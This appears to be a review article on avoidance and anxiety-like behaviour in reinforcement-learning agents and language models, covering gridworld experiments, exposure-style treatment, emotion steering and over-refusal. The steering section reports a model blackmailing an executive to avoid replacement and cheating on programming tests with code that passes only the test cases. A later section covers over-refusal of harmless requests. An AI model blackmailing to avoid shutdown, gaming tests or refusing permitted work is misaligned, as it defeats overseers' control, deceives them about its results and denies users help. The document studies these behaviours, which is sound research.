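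Suppose the agent at the passage thinks there is a probability q that somebody has removed the trap, and that otherwise the trap is certain to spring. Entering is worth 3.5 without the trap and −5.5 with it. If the agent expects to pass N times, including this one, a test is worthwhile when

q × 3.5 × N > (1 − q) × 5.5

When q is 10 per cent, the agent should test if it expects at least 15 visits. If it expects only one visit, it should test only if q is above 61 per cent. Tests are therefore most valuable early in an agent's life and for options that come up often.

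A test with a smaller penalty changes this a great deal. If the agent can throw a stone into the passage for a penalty of 0.5 and see whether the trap springs, then at q = 10 per cent the test brings a net gain from the second visit onwards. Finding such a test is often a better use of a designer's time than adjusting the agent's level of caution. It could be a camera on a pole, a low-speed trial or a small purchase before a large one. The test has to be informative, however, or it will be equivalent to the injured agent's waiting.

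The agent should also allow for dangers that go away. If it assumes that the world never changes, q will stay at zero after it has seen the trap, and no number of future visits will justify a test. If it instead assumes a 2 per cent chance each day that somebody removes the trap, q rises to almost 8 per cent after four days, which is enough to justify a test if the agent expects 20 more visits. If the trap springs again, q returns to zero and the agent has to wait before another test is worth the risk.

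#### Dangers that nobody should test directly

The inequality compares averages, so using it assumes that later gains can make up for an injury. Those gains cannot compensate if the agent is destroyed before it collects them, or if the harm falls on someone else. In such cases, a designer may set a limit on the total chance of a catastrophe. If the limit is 0.1 per cent over the agent's lifetime, a single test with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is ruled out, however many visits it might make possible.

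Each harmless trial of an action provides very little evidence about whether it can cause a rare catastrophe. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that an action is safe and that it causes a catastrophe 1 per cent of the time. One harmless trial lowers the probability that the action is dangerous from 50 to only about 49.7 per cent. To rule out a 1 per cent risk with 95 per cent confidence, the agent would need 299 harmless trials in a row. If the risk is real, that many trials have a 95 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe at least once.

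For these dangers, the evidence has to come from somewhere else, such as an inspection, a simulator, records of past accidents, or a mentor who already knows whether the danger is present. If none of these is available, the agent should stay away, even though the danger may have gone. It can still record what it loses each time it stays away, so that its designer can see when the total loss is large enough to justify an inspection.

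## Anxiety-like disorders induced and treated in artificial agents

Researchers can move an artificial agent from normal behaviour to severe avoidance and back, which they cannot do with a patient. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) proposed analysing failures of AI systems as if they were mental disorders. Since then, a few researchers have deliberately trained agents to avoid too much. The low-threshold fear agent of Sanchez and colleagues, by contrast, became too avoidant by accident.

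Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed (2024), in *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, made an early attempt in a small grid with moving obstacles. One of their agents hid in corners and turned on the spot to keep obstacles out of view, behaviour the researchers compared to an anxiety disorder. It reached the goal in 37 per cent of test episodes, against 79 per cent for an ordinary agent. But its reward function penalised being near the goal as well as seeing obstacles, so training taught it to stay away from the goal. The researchers chose the anxiety label after watching the behaviour, and they reported single training runs.

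### An agent penalised for seeing danger

In July 2026, Hari Prasad set out to fix these weaknesses in a larger study, *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Prasad produced seven disorder-like behaviours, each by changing one term in the reward or the discount factor. Prasad chose the main measure of each behaviour before running the experiments and repeated every condition with several random seeds (different random starting points for training).

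The agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It sees a seven-by-seven patch of the grid and can turn left, turn right or move forward. One part of its network chooses actions, and another part, the critic, estimates values. The critic also receives six numbers called appraisals, after the theory that emotions arise from judging how events affect one's goals. The anxiety experiment depends on one of them:

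coping potential = 1 − (threats in view / all threats)

At each step, the anxious agent loses

penalty = dose × (1 − coping potential)

With a dose of 0.1 and half of the threats in view, the agent loses 0.05 per step. The penalty applies whenever a threat is in view, even if the agent is in no danger of touching it.

The main test used a gridworld with two equally distant goals. The better goal lay behind a corridor lined with lava, and the other, worth 15 per cent as much, had an open approach. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps and then played 40 test episodes. Four kinds of agent without the penalty served as controls.

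| Agent | Choices of the risky goal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 73% |
| Critic with random numbers instead of appraisals | 60% |
| Critic with appraisals | 53% |
| PPO with a curiosity bonus | 100% |
| Anxious, dose 0.01 | 43% |
| Anxious, dose 0.03 | 20% |
| Anxious, dose 0.1 | 10% |
| Anxious, dose 0.3 | 0% |

The anxious agents still reached a goal, so they had not simply failed to learn the task. Prasad describes the effect as graded, but a higher dose seems to have made more agents avoid the risky goal rather than making each agent slightly more avoidant. The published confidence intervals are what 30 agents per dose would give if each agent either always or never took the risky goal. On that reading, 13 of the 30 took it at the lowest dose, then 6, 3 and none as the dose increased.

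The fairest comparison is with the unpenalised agents that had the same critic, and 53 per cent of them took the risky goal. The drop to 43 per cent at the lowest dose could easily be due to chance, but the drops at higher doses are too large for that.

#### Scrambling the threat signal

To test whether any penalty of this size would disrupt the agent, Prasad kept the highest dose but broke the link between the penalty and the threats. One version shuffled the appraisals between situations, one replaced them with random numbers, and one tied the penalty to a different appraisal. Agents with the link intact never took the risky goal and stayed 6.6 squares from the lava on average, while those with it broken avoided the risky goal at most 20 per cent of the time and stayed 3.0 to 3.5 squares away.

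The avoidance therefore depends on penalising the sight of threats. This is expected, because a penalty that is equally likely on both routes gives no reason to prefer either. The result also doesn't show that appraisal theory matters, since coping potential is just a count of the lava in view.

Somewhat surprisingly, agents with a scrambled penalty took the risky goal more often than agents with no penalty. The noise in their rewards may have kept them from settling too early on the safe goal.

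#### What the penalty explains

Prasad accepts that an agent penalised for threats will avoid them, and treats the dose experiment as a check that the method works. At the highest dose, avoidance is the best response to the altered reward. Suppose the better goal gives a reward of 1 and an agent sees half of the lava for ten steps on the way. At a dose of 0.3, it loses 1.5, more than the 0.85 it gains by choosing the better goal.

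At a dose of 0.03, the same trip loses only 0.15, so the corridor is still much better. Even with all of the lava in view, the safe goal would be better only if the trip took more than 28 steps. Yet 80 per cent of agents at this dose chose the safe goal, probably because the penalty discouraged them early in training, when they met it on every approach but had seldom reached the better goal.

Some of the other effects that Prasad counts as emergent also follow closely from the design. For example, reckless agents behaved in the opposite way to anxious ones, but their training penalised them for keeping threats out of view, which gave them the opposite incentive.

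### Removing the cause and forcing exposure

In the central experiment, Prasad continued training the most severely anxious agents without the penalty. Afterwards they chose the risky goal only 20 per cent of the time. There were five agents, and the published figures are consistent with one recovering completely and the other four not recovering at all.

The trauma agents behaved the same way. They had trained in a grid where a square on the short route to the goal gave a shock, and had learned to take a long detour. After the shocks stopped, they used the short route 20 per cent of the time.

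In contrast, three other kinds of agent recovered as soon as their altered reward returned to normal: reckless agents, agents that had received a bonus for sitting on a "drug" square, and agents that had received one for repeatedly returning to a checkpoint. The drug agents, for instance, went from spending most of their time on the square to spending none, because sitting there earned nothing without the bonus. The anxious agent had no such reason to change, because the safe goal still gave the same small reward as before.

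Prasad first tried to treat the agent by rewarding it for reaching the feared route, but this failed because an avoidant agent never went there. Prasad then penalised the safe route instead, gradually reducing the penalty from 0.5 to zero during training. If the penalty applied once per trip and the safe goal was worth 0.15, the safe route was at first worth −0.35. It would become worthwhile again only when the penalty fell below 30 per cent of its starting value, so the agent had to discover the better goal before then.

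| Agent and measure | Original cause kept | Original cause removed | Graded exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety: chose the risky goal | 0% | 20% | 93% |
| Trauma: took the short route | 0% | 20% | 90% |

These tests used the original grids, with no penalty left on the safe route, so the agents were not just avoiding a new punishment. The figures are consistent with complete recovery in 14 of 15 anxious agents and 9 of 10 trauma agents. The groups were small, but if removal and exposure worked equally well, a gap as large as the one between 1 of 5 and 14 of 15 would arise by chance only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

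### Exposure therapy for people

In exposure therapy, a therapist and patient identify the situations the patient fears. The patient then enters them under guidance and stays until an agreed stopping point, without escaping or using rituals to feel safer. Brown and colleagues describe this as guided exploration of situations the patient has been avoiding. The fading penalty has a similar purpose, discouraging the agent's usual escape until it has tried the alternative.

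The failed reward also roughly parallels a major obstacle in human therapy, getting patients to begin. Brown and colleagues cite studies in which people who avoided more before treatment did worse, even after accounting for symptom severity. Avoidance also tends to fall before other symptoms. These findings support treating avoidance as a target in itself. Meacham and Bergstrom likewise note that the foxes in their model, which wrongly give up on a good environment, would benefit from exposure.

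But therapists do not punish patients for avoiding what they fear. They explain the treatment and agree on the steps with the patient, who can learn from what they say. Many patients have also never experienced the outcome they fear, whereas the anxious agent received a penalty whenever lava came into view.

Recovery is also less reliable in people. Brown and colleagues call exposure therapy only moderately effective, and some patients relapse. They suggest that treatment may correct a patient's estimates of particular situations but not how the patient learns, which would leave the patient vulnerable to relapse. The agents' recovery lasted after the penalty on the safe route faded, but Prasad did not test whether they would relapse more easily than an untreated agent if the original penalty returned.

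The treated agents faced only the grid in which they had trained, so there was also no test of whether recovery spread to other places. In people, exposure works more broadly when it addresses the core fear. Brown and colleagues give the example of two people who both clean obsessively, one to protect family members from germs and the other to keep control of their surroundings. Practising leaving a room at work uncleaned may do little for the first person if the family never goes there.

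The cleaning example also shows a limit of the comparison with clinical disorders. Prasad argues that avoidance needs active exposure, while compulsive checking stops once its reward is gone. But exposure is also a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. The checking agent recovered easily because only an external bonus maintained its behaviour, and no therapist can stop a patient's compulsion by removing such a bonus.

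### Lost evidence or too little exploration

According to Prasad, avoidance persists because the safe policy keeps working and the agent never encounters evidence that would change it. This information restriction could happen in two ways. The agent may have learned that the corridor is bad and need new experience to correct that estimate. Or it may have settled into a routine and almost stopped trying anything else, regardless of how it would value the corridor.

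Several results suggest that the treatment corrected a lack of exploration that healthy agents had as well. Almost half of the unpenalised agents with the appraisal critic settled for a goal worth 15 per cent of the alternative, although nothing had made them anxious. A curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for unfamiliar observations, raised choices of the risky goal to 100 per cent. After exposure, formerly anxious agents chose that goal in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 53 or 73 per cent for agents that had never been anxious.

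Prasad also trained "impulsive" agents to discount future rewards heavily, so they took a small nearby reward instead of a larger distant one. When training continued with normal discounting, they still never chose the larger reward. No threat was involved, so this kind of persistence does not require fear.

An agent in this trap can have little chance of escaping. As a rough calculation, suppose reaching the better goal requires five moves in a row, each of which the agent now makes only 5 per cent of the time. It will reach the goal about once in 3.2 million episodes, so its chance of ever reaching it in 40,000 episodes is about 1 in 80.

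Becoming anxious is much easier than recovering. When Prasad turned on the penalty, healthy agents developed nearly the full avoidance within 150,000 steps, a quarter of the original training. This is the asymmetry behind the hot-stove effect, since only an agent that uses the corridor can notice a change there.

One way to separate the two explanations is to check the critic's estimates for the corridor after removing the penalty. A low estimate would suggest that the agent had learned to expect harm, and a high one would mean that it was not acting on its own estimates. Another way is to give the exposure treatment to agents that had settled for the safe goal without ever being anxious. If 93 per cent of them also switched, the treatment would be a general remedy for poor exploration. Prasad ran neither test and did not try a curiosity bonus as a treatment.

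But curiosity alone might be a dangerous treatment. In another grid, where the only way through a strip of lava was a gap, agents with the same bonus kept exploring the lava and reached the goal only 6 per cent of the time. Penalising one safe route steers the agent towards another that the designer already knows it can survive. If the corridor really were too dangerous, the same treatment would teach the agent to take a bad risk.

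### A planner that remembers poisoned food

Avoidance can also persist in an agent that plans perfectly well, if its map contains an outdated warning. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, simulated an agent that searches for food on a ten-by-ten grid. The agent can see all the food but can't tell which pieces are poisonous. When it eats something poisonous or finds little to eat, it marks the area with a bad memory. It plans with A*, a standard method for finding the cheapest route across a map, and adds a charge for each bad memory along the way:

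cost of a route = number of moves + charge for bad memories

In one logged example, the agent took 12 moves to reach food that it could have reached in 10. The bad memories added up to 5.04 on the longer route and 5.82 on the shorter one. The detour therefore added two moves and avoided about 0.79 units of bad memory, which is worthwhile if one unit is worse than about 2.5 moves. In the other example, the agent took five moves to reach one piece of food when it could have reached another in four.

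Howard calls this phobic avoidance. The planner chose correctly given the charges, but the detours were probably unnecessary. Food disappears once the agent eats it and new food appears at a random location, so the poison that caused a bad memory is no longer there. The harm also came from eating, so walking past the same place would have been safe. Still, the detours added only one or two moves, and two examples are too few to show how often such avoidance happens or how much food the agent loses to it over time.

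The remedy here would differ from the one for Prasad's agents. If a designer erased the bad memories, A* would find the shorter route the next time it planned, without exposure. Prasad's agents have no separate memory to erase, because training has built the avoidance into the policy. Zorowitz and colleagues used this difference between model-based and model-free learning to explain why anxiety might outlast a change in belief.

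#### Fourteen kinds of "neurosis"

Howard uses "neurosis" to mean behaviour that follows from a machine's internal logic but looks counterproductive to someone who knows the real situation. The paper describes 14 types. In "paralysis", a robot keeps comparing two nearly equal routes and takes neither. In "exploration paralysis", it stays in the part of the map it knows even though its goal is outside it. In "policy oscillation", its concern about risk rises after a scare and then fades, so it switches between a short, risky route and a long, safe one. Howard classes the phobia mainly as "belief incoherence", a lasting disagreement between a short-range and a long-range judgement about what to do next.

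One type of anxiety-like disorder can arise from a simple rule. Suppose an agent always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear value. Square A has a value of 0.1, and its lowest-valued neighbour, B, has a value of 0.3. All of B's other neighbours have values of 0.4 or more. The agent will go back and forth between A and B forever, although neither square is dangerous. If it could not immediately reverse its last move, it would leave the loop.

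In most of the suggested remedies, the robot commits to a plan for several steps, or switches only if the new plan is better by a set margin. For example, if the robot scores two routes at about 20 and small errors change these estimates by 0.2, a margin of 1 stops it from turning round each time their order changes. Many of the 14 behaviours need no memory of harm, so they are closer to indecision than to fear. Howard illustrates the behaviours with diagrams and gives simulation results only for the phobia.

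#### Proposed tests and repairs

Small fixes may miss problems that arise only when several behaviours combine. Howard therefore proposes creating difficult worlds for the agent with genetic programming, which generates candidate programs and repeatedly varies the most successful ones. A world would score highly if it made the agent delay helping someone, disobey a clear instruction to proceed or waste energy. The worst cases would become a permanent test set.

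To repair an agent, engineers would first replay a failure while replacing the activity in one layer of its network with activity from a similar successful run. If the behaviour became normal, that layer would be part of the cause. They would then add readable rules to block or correct bad actions, and retrain the agent to act well without them. They would accept a repair only if it improved performance on the test cases without harming performance on ordinary tasks, and if the failure returned when they switched the repair off.

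The last check is useful because it requires evidence that the repair caused the improvement. But Howard reports no results for the tests or the repairs. The proposal also assumes a neural network, whereas the food-seeking agent's avoidance comes from charges on a map. For that agent, it would be simpler to let old memories fade or to check a marked area again from a safe distance.

### From gridworlds to larger agents and patients

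Prasad's attempt to move the anxiety experiment to a more realistic setting failed. The agents received images from a three-dimensional room and had no appraisal critic. Penalties for movement and bonuses for a drug object changed their behaviour much as they had in the grids. The anxiety penalty had no effect, because even the unpenalised agents took the safe route every time. Prasad reasonably attributes this to the design of the room, but the anxiety result still depends on one small grid. The failure also shows that the measure cannot distinguish an anxious agent from one that avoids the risky route for some other reason.

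The case for calling these states disorders is weaker still. Prasad presents the labels as computational analogies and says they have not been checked against data from people or animals. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) argues that any claim of psychopathology in an AI system needs evidence about its internal processing, because behaviour that looks like a symptom may have a different cause. Prasad did compare what the agents' networks had learned to represent. On a scale where 1 means identical, the anxious agents scored 0.87 for similarity to healthy ones, and the checking agents scored 0.56. This fits the idea that anxious agents represent the grid much as healthy ones do and differ mainly in how they act, but it does not show what they predict they will find in the corridor.

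The experiment is a reason to retest larger agents' behaviour after removing an excessive penalty. The trap could occur in any agent that learns only from its own actions, if its old policy still earns some reward and discovering the better one takes several unusual moves. Training on many varied tasks might free an agent by leading it through a similar situation, and demonstrations could also supply the missing experience. Prasad's experiments do not show how often either would be enough.

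## Fear-like states and caution in language models

The agents in Prasad's gridworlds avoided danger because training had penalised them for seeing it. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they encode about fear from human writing. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous body of this writing, and the model can predict a frightened character's words better if it represents fear internally. They then train it further to act as a helpful assistant.

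Researchers have two ways to create an anxiety-like state in a language model. They can put emotional text in the prompt, which the model processes before responding, or they can find the internal activity that goes with an emotion and strengthen or weaken it. So far, frightening text has tended to make models less careful. The effect of changing the internal activity depends on the emotion and the task.

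### Frightening text in the prompt

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models increases exploration and bias*, took up Schulz and Dayan's idea of a computational psychiatry for computers. They had GPT-3.5, now long out of date, write about 100 words on something that made it sad and anxious, something that made it happy and relaxed, or a fact it knew. They then placed one of these texts before each task they tested it on.

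The first task was an anxiety questionnaire with 21 statements, which the model rated from 1 (almost never true) to 4 (almost always true). Its average rating was 2.53 after the anxious texts, 2.03 after the neutral ones and 1.77 after the happy ones.

A language model's score on an anxiety questionnaire measures how closely its output matches the concept of anxiety, not whether it feels anxious. The model calculates which answer is likely to follow the preceding text, and anxious answers are more likely to follow an anxious paragraph. *FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) explains that giving a model a clinical questionnaire doesn't presuppose that it has experiences. To find out whether the model has become more careful, researchers have to measure its behavior in other tasks.

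Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 choose between two imaginary slot machines, in 200 games of ten rounds after each text. They modelled its choices as

P(machine 1) = Φ(b₁V + b₂V/T + b₃R)

Here Φ converts the sum into a probability, V is the estimated difference in value between the machines, T is the total uncertainty about them, and R is how much more uncertain the model is about machine 1 than about machine 2. A model with a high b₁ exploits what it has learned, one with a high b₂ chooses more randomly as uncertainty grows, and one with a high b₃ chooses the less familiar machine more often.

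GPT-3.5 exploited less, explored more in both ways, and won less after the anxious texts than after the happy ones. In this game, one try of each machine was usually enough to identify the better one, so further exploration mostly wasted rounds. An avoidant player would instead have stayed with the machine it knew.

The last task measured social bias. One question described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asked which was uncomfortable with the phone. The correct answer was that there was not enough information to tell. Compared with the neutral texts, the anxious texts raised the odds of a biased answer by about 42 per cent and the happy texts by about 13 per cent. The anxious texts thus made the model less likely to give the cautious response, which was to withhold judgement.

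#### Trauma and relaxation

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80, either alone or after one of five first-person accounts of traumatic events, each about 300 words long. GPT-4 scored 30.8 without an account and 67.8 on average after one, which in people would count as low and high anxiety respectively. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, the average was 44.4. Neutral text raised the score less than the traumatic accounts did, and when it followed an account, it lowered the score less than the relaxation exercises did.

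Ben-Zion and colleagues call "state anxiety" a metaphor. GPT-4 may simply have answered as the narrator of the account would. They measured only GPT-4's questionnaire answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the relaxation text improved the model's decisions.

Kuznetsov and colleagues measured how often ten newer models complied with harmful requests. Stressful stories raised the overall rate from 1.58 to 2.61 per cent, while relaxing ones had no detectable effect. The increase was statistically clear in only five of the models, but none of the ten became reliably more careful.

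Models also receive frightening text from frightened users. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) compared replies to patients with an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, who feared either a rupture or the treatment. GPT-5.4 used 1.03 hedging words per 100 when patients feared a rupture and 1.35 when they feared treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 included a disclaimer in more than 93 per cent of its replies to each group. The anxiety in this study was the patient's, and hedging is only a rough measure of caution, since a vague reply may be no safer than a clear one.

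### Emotions inside the network

A prompt changes many things in a model at once. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) instead altered individual emotion representations in their company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers first had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. When a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called its activity. For each emotion, the researchers averaged this activity over the emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity, which they call an emotion vector.

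The vectors respond to meaning as well as emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, feeling great, and wanting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the words the model is processing or about to produce. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting activity corresponding to a mood, and they stress that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

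To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, they added them to the network's activity while it worked, a method called steering:

new activity = old activity + s × typical size of the activity × emotion vector

The emotion vector here has length 1, and s sets the strength. A negative s weakens the emotion.

In one scenario, the model plays a company's AI assistant and learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. With s = 0.05, the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent and the "calm" vector lowered it to 0. Weakening "calm" by the same amount raised it to 66 per cent. The experiment used an early version of the model because the final one too often recognised the scenario as a test.

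The results were similar for programming tasks that the model could not solve honestly. When the researchers strongly weakened "desperate", the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. When they strongly strengthened it, the rate rose to about 70 per cent. In the example they describe, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, so someone reading it would have missed the cause.

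Anxiety differs from desperation, and the "nervous" vector had the opposite effect. Weakening it increased blackmail and led the model to express fewer moral reservations, so something like nervousness seems to restrain the model in this scenario. The contrast between nervousness and desperation loosely resembles how distant threats inhibit action in people while imminent ones provoke it, but the experiment did not vary how close the threat was. Unpleasant emotion alone does not explain the results, because strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail.

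Some vectors are also active during behaviour that looks overcautious. In transcripts from the model's training, the "unsettled" and "paranoid" vectors were active while the model repeatedly checked its answers. The researchers did not report steering these vectors to test whether they caused the checking.

### A fear direction and unsafe buildings

The most direct test of whether a fear-like state makes a model more cautious comes from engineering. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model that processes images and text, to inspect photographs of 65 buildings after earthquakes. Experts had classed 37 of the buildings as unsafe. The model flagged 10 of these and none of the other 28.

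Zhou obtained a fear direction from photographs of frightening and neutral scenes, excluding pictures of damaged buildings, disasters and similar subjects. Adding half of the average difference in activations between the two kinds of scene to three late layers made the model flag many more buildings, and subtracting the same amount made it flag none.

A model can flag more unsafe buildings because it has become better at recognising them or because it needs less evidence before raising the alarm. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of unsafe buildings that the model flags, F is the share of other buildings that it flags, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

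d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to raise the alarm. These are the results, with the counts worked out from Zhou's published rates:

| Change to the model | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Other buildings flagged (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
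| Random direction of the same size | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Lower threshold, no steering | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

The fear direction mainly lowered the amount of evidence the model needed to flag a building as unsafe. A happiness direction had almost no effect on how many unsafe buildings it flagged. The apparent loss of discrimination is less certain, because if the original model had wrongly flagged just one building, its d′ would have been about 1.03, the same as with fear added. The fear direction's advantage over lowering the threshold is also uncertain, since it flagged only three more unsafe buildings and raised three fewer false alarms.

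Zhou could not compare fear with sadness, because every sadness direction strong enough to test made the model label almost all the scenes sad. The effect may therefore come from negative emotion in general. Adding and subtracting the fear direction both raised the average severity in the model's written reports but moved its final decisions in opposite directions, so the fear direction did not simply make the damage look worse.

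Whether the added caution is useful depends on how common unsafe buildings are and how much worse it is to miss one than to close a safe one. In this sample, where more than half the buildings were unsafe, steering found 18 more unsafe buildings but produced 10 false alarms. If the same rates held in a town where 50 of 1,000 buildings were unsafe, steering would find about 24 more and flag about 340 safe ones.

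### Refusing harmless requests

Language models can also be too cautious about what they will help with. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing a request that sounds harmful but is not. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program.

To separate this from justified refusal, researchers need to test models on both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. A model that refuses everything would score perfectly if tested only on harmful requests. The refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests correspond to F and H in the building test. If further training cuts a model's refusals of harmless requests from 20 to 5 per cent, but also cuts its refusals of harmful ones from 98 to 90 per cent, d′ stays at about 2.9. The model refuses less often but is no better at telling the two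 kinds of request apart. If it still refused 98 per cent of the harmful requests, d′ would rise to 3.7.

The labels are not always clear-cut. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) combined public benchmarks into a pool of 7,664 requests, of which 5,914 were harmless, 601 harmful and 1,149 controversial. People may reasonably disagree about whether refusing a controversial request is excessive.

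Recognising a refusal has also become harder. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72 per cent of the 144 refusals that GPT-4o gave without a reason used identical wording, whereas newer models vary their wording and give reasons. A program that searches for stock phrases can therefore count too many refusals or too few. In the *Door-in-the-Face* tests, such a program counted refusals in 32.8 per cent of GPT-5 mini's replies, while a judge that assessed the whole reply counted 20.9 per cent. The program's count was higher because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Claude Opus 5, the program counted 7.0 per cent and the judge 11.5 per cent. These figures include replies to harmful requests, so they are not over-refusal rates.

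Older over-refusal tests are now too easy to distinguish current models well, but some harder ones still reveal overcaution. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6 per cent. The model refused only 6.2 per cent, and a separate program that screens requests blocked the other 17.4 per cent. Most of this overcaution therefore can't be explained by a fear-like state or anything else inside the model. To reduce that part, the developer would have to adjust the screening program.

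Refusals also differ in how much they withhold. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades replies on a five-point scale. A full answer scores 1, a partial answer or safe alternative scores 2, and a reply that refuses even harmless related requests or ends the conversation scores 5. To reduce over-refusal, its training method rewards the model for being helpful and for not refusing when a request is harmless.

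#### Is over-refusal related to fear?

No study seems to link over-refusal to fear-like representations, so its resemblance to anxious avoidance is only behavioural. Developers could produce the same behaviour by penalising harmful answers too heavily in training, which would be more like high sensitivity to punishment.

The nearest evidence is indirect. Sofroniew and colleagues mention earlier work by Zou and colleagues in which steering with emotion representations changed how often a model refused. In their own training transcripts, however, Sofroniew and colleagues singled out the "angry" vector as active when the model refused harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) identified directions for refusal without reference to emotion. Adding these directions generally made models refuse requests they would otherwise have accepted, though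 the size of the effect varied widely between model families.

A direct test would strengthen and weaken the "afraid" and "nervous" vectors while the model answered matched harmful and harmless requests. It would compare the results with those for random directions and other unpleasant emotions, and check that the fear vectors do not overlap with the refusal directions. If fear has the same effect as it did with the buildings, strengthening it should make the model refuse more of both kinds of request without making it better at telling them apart.
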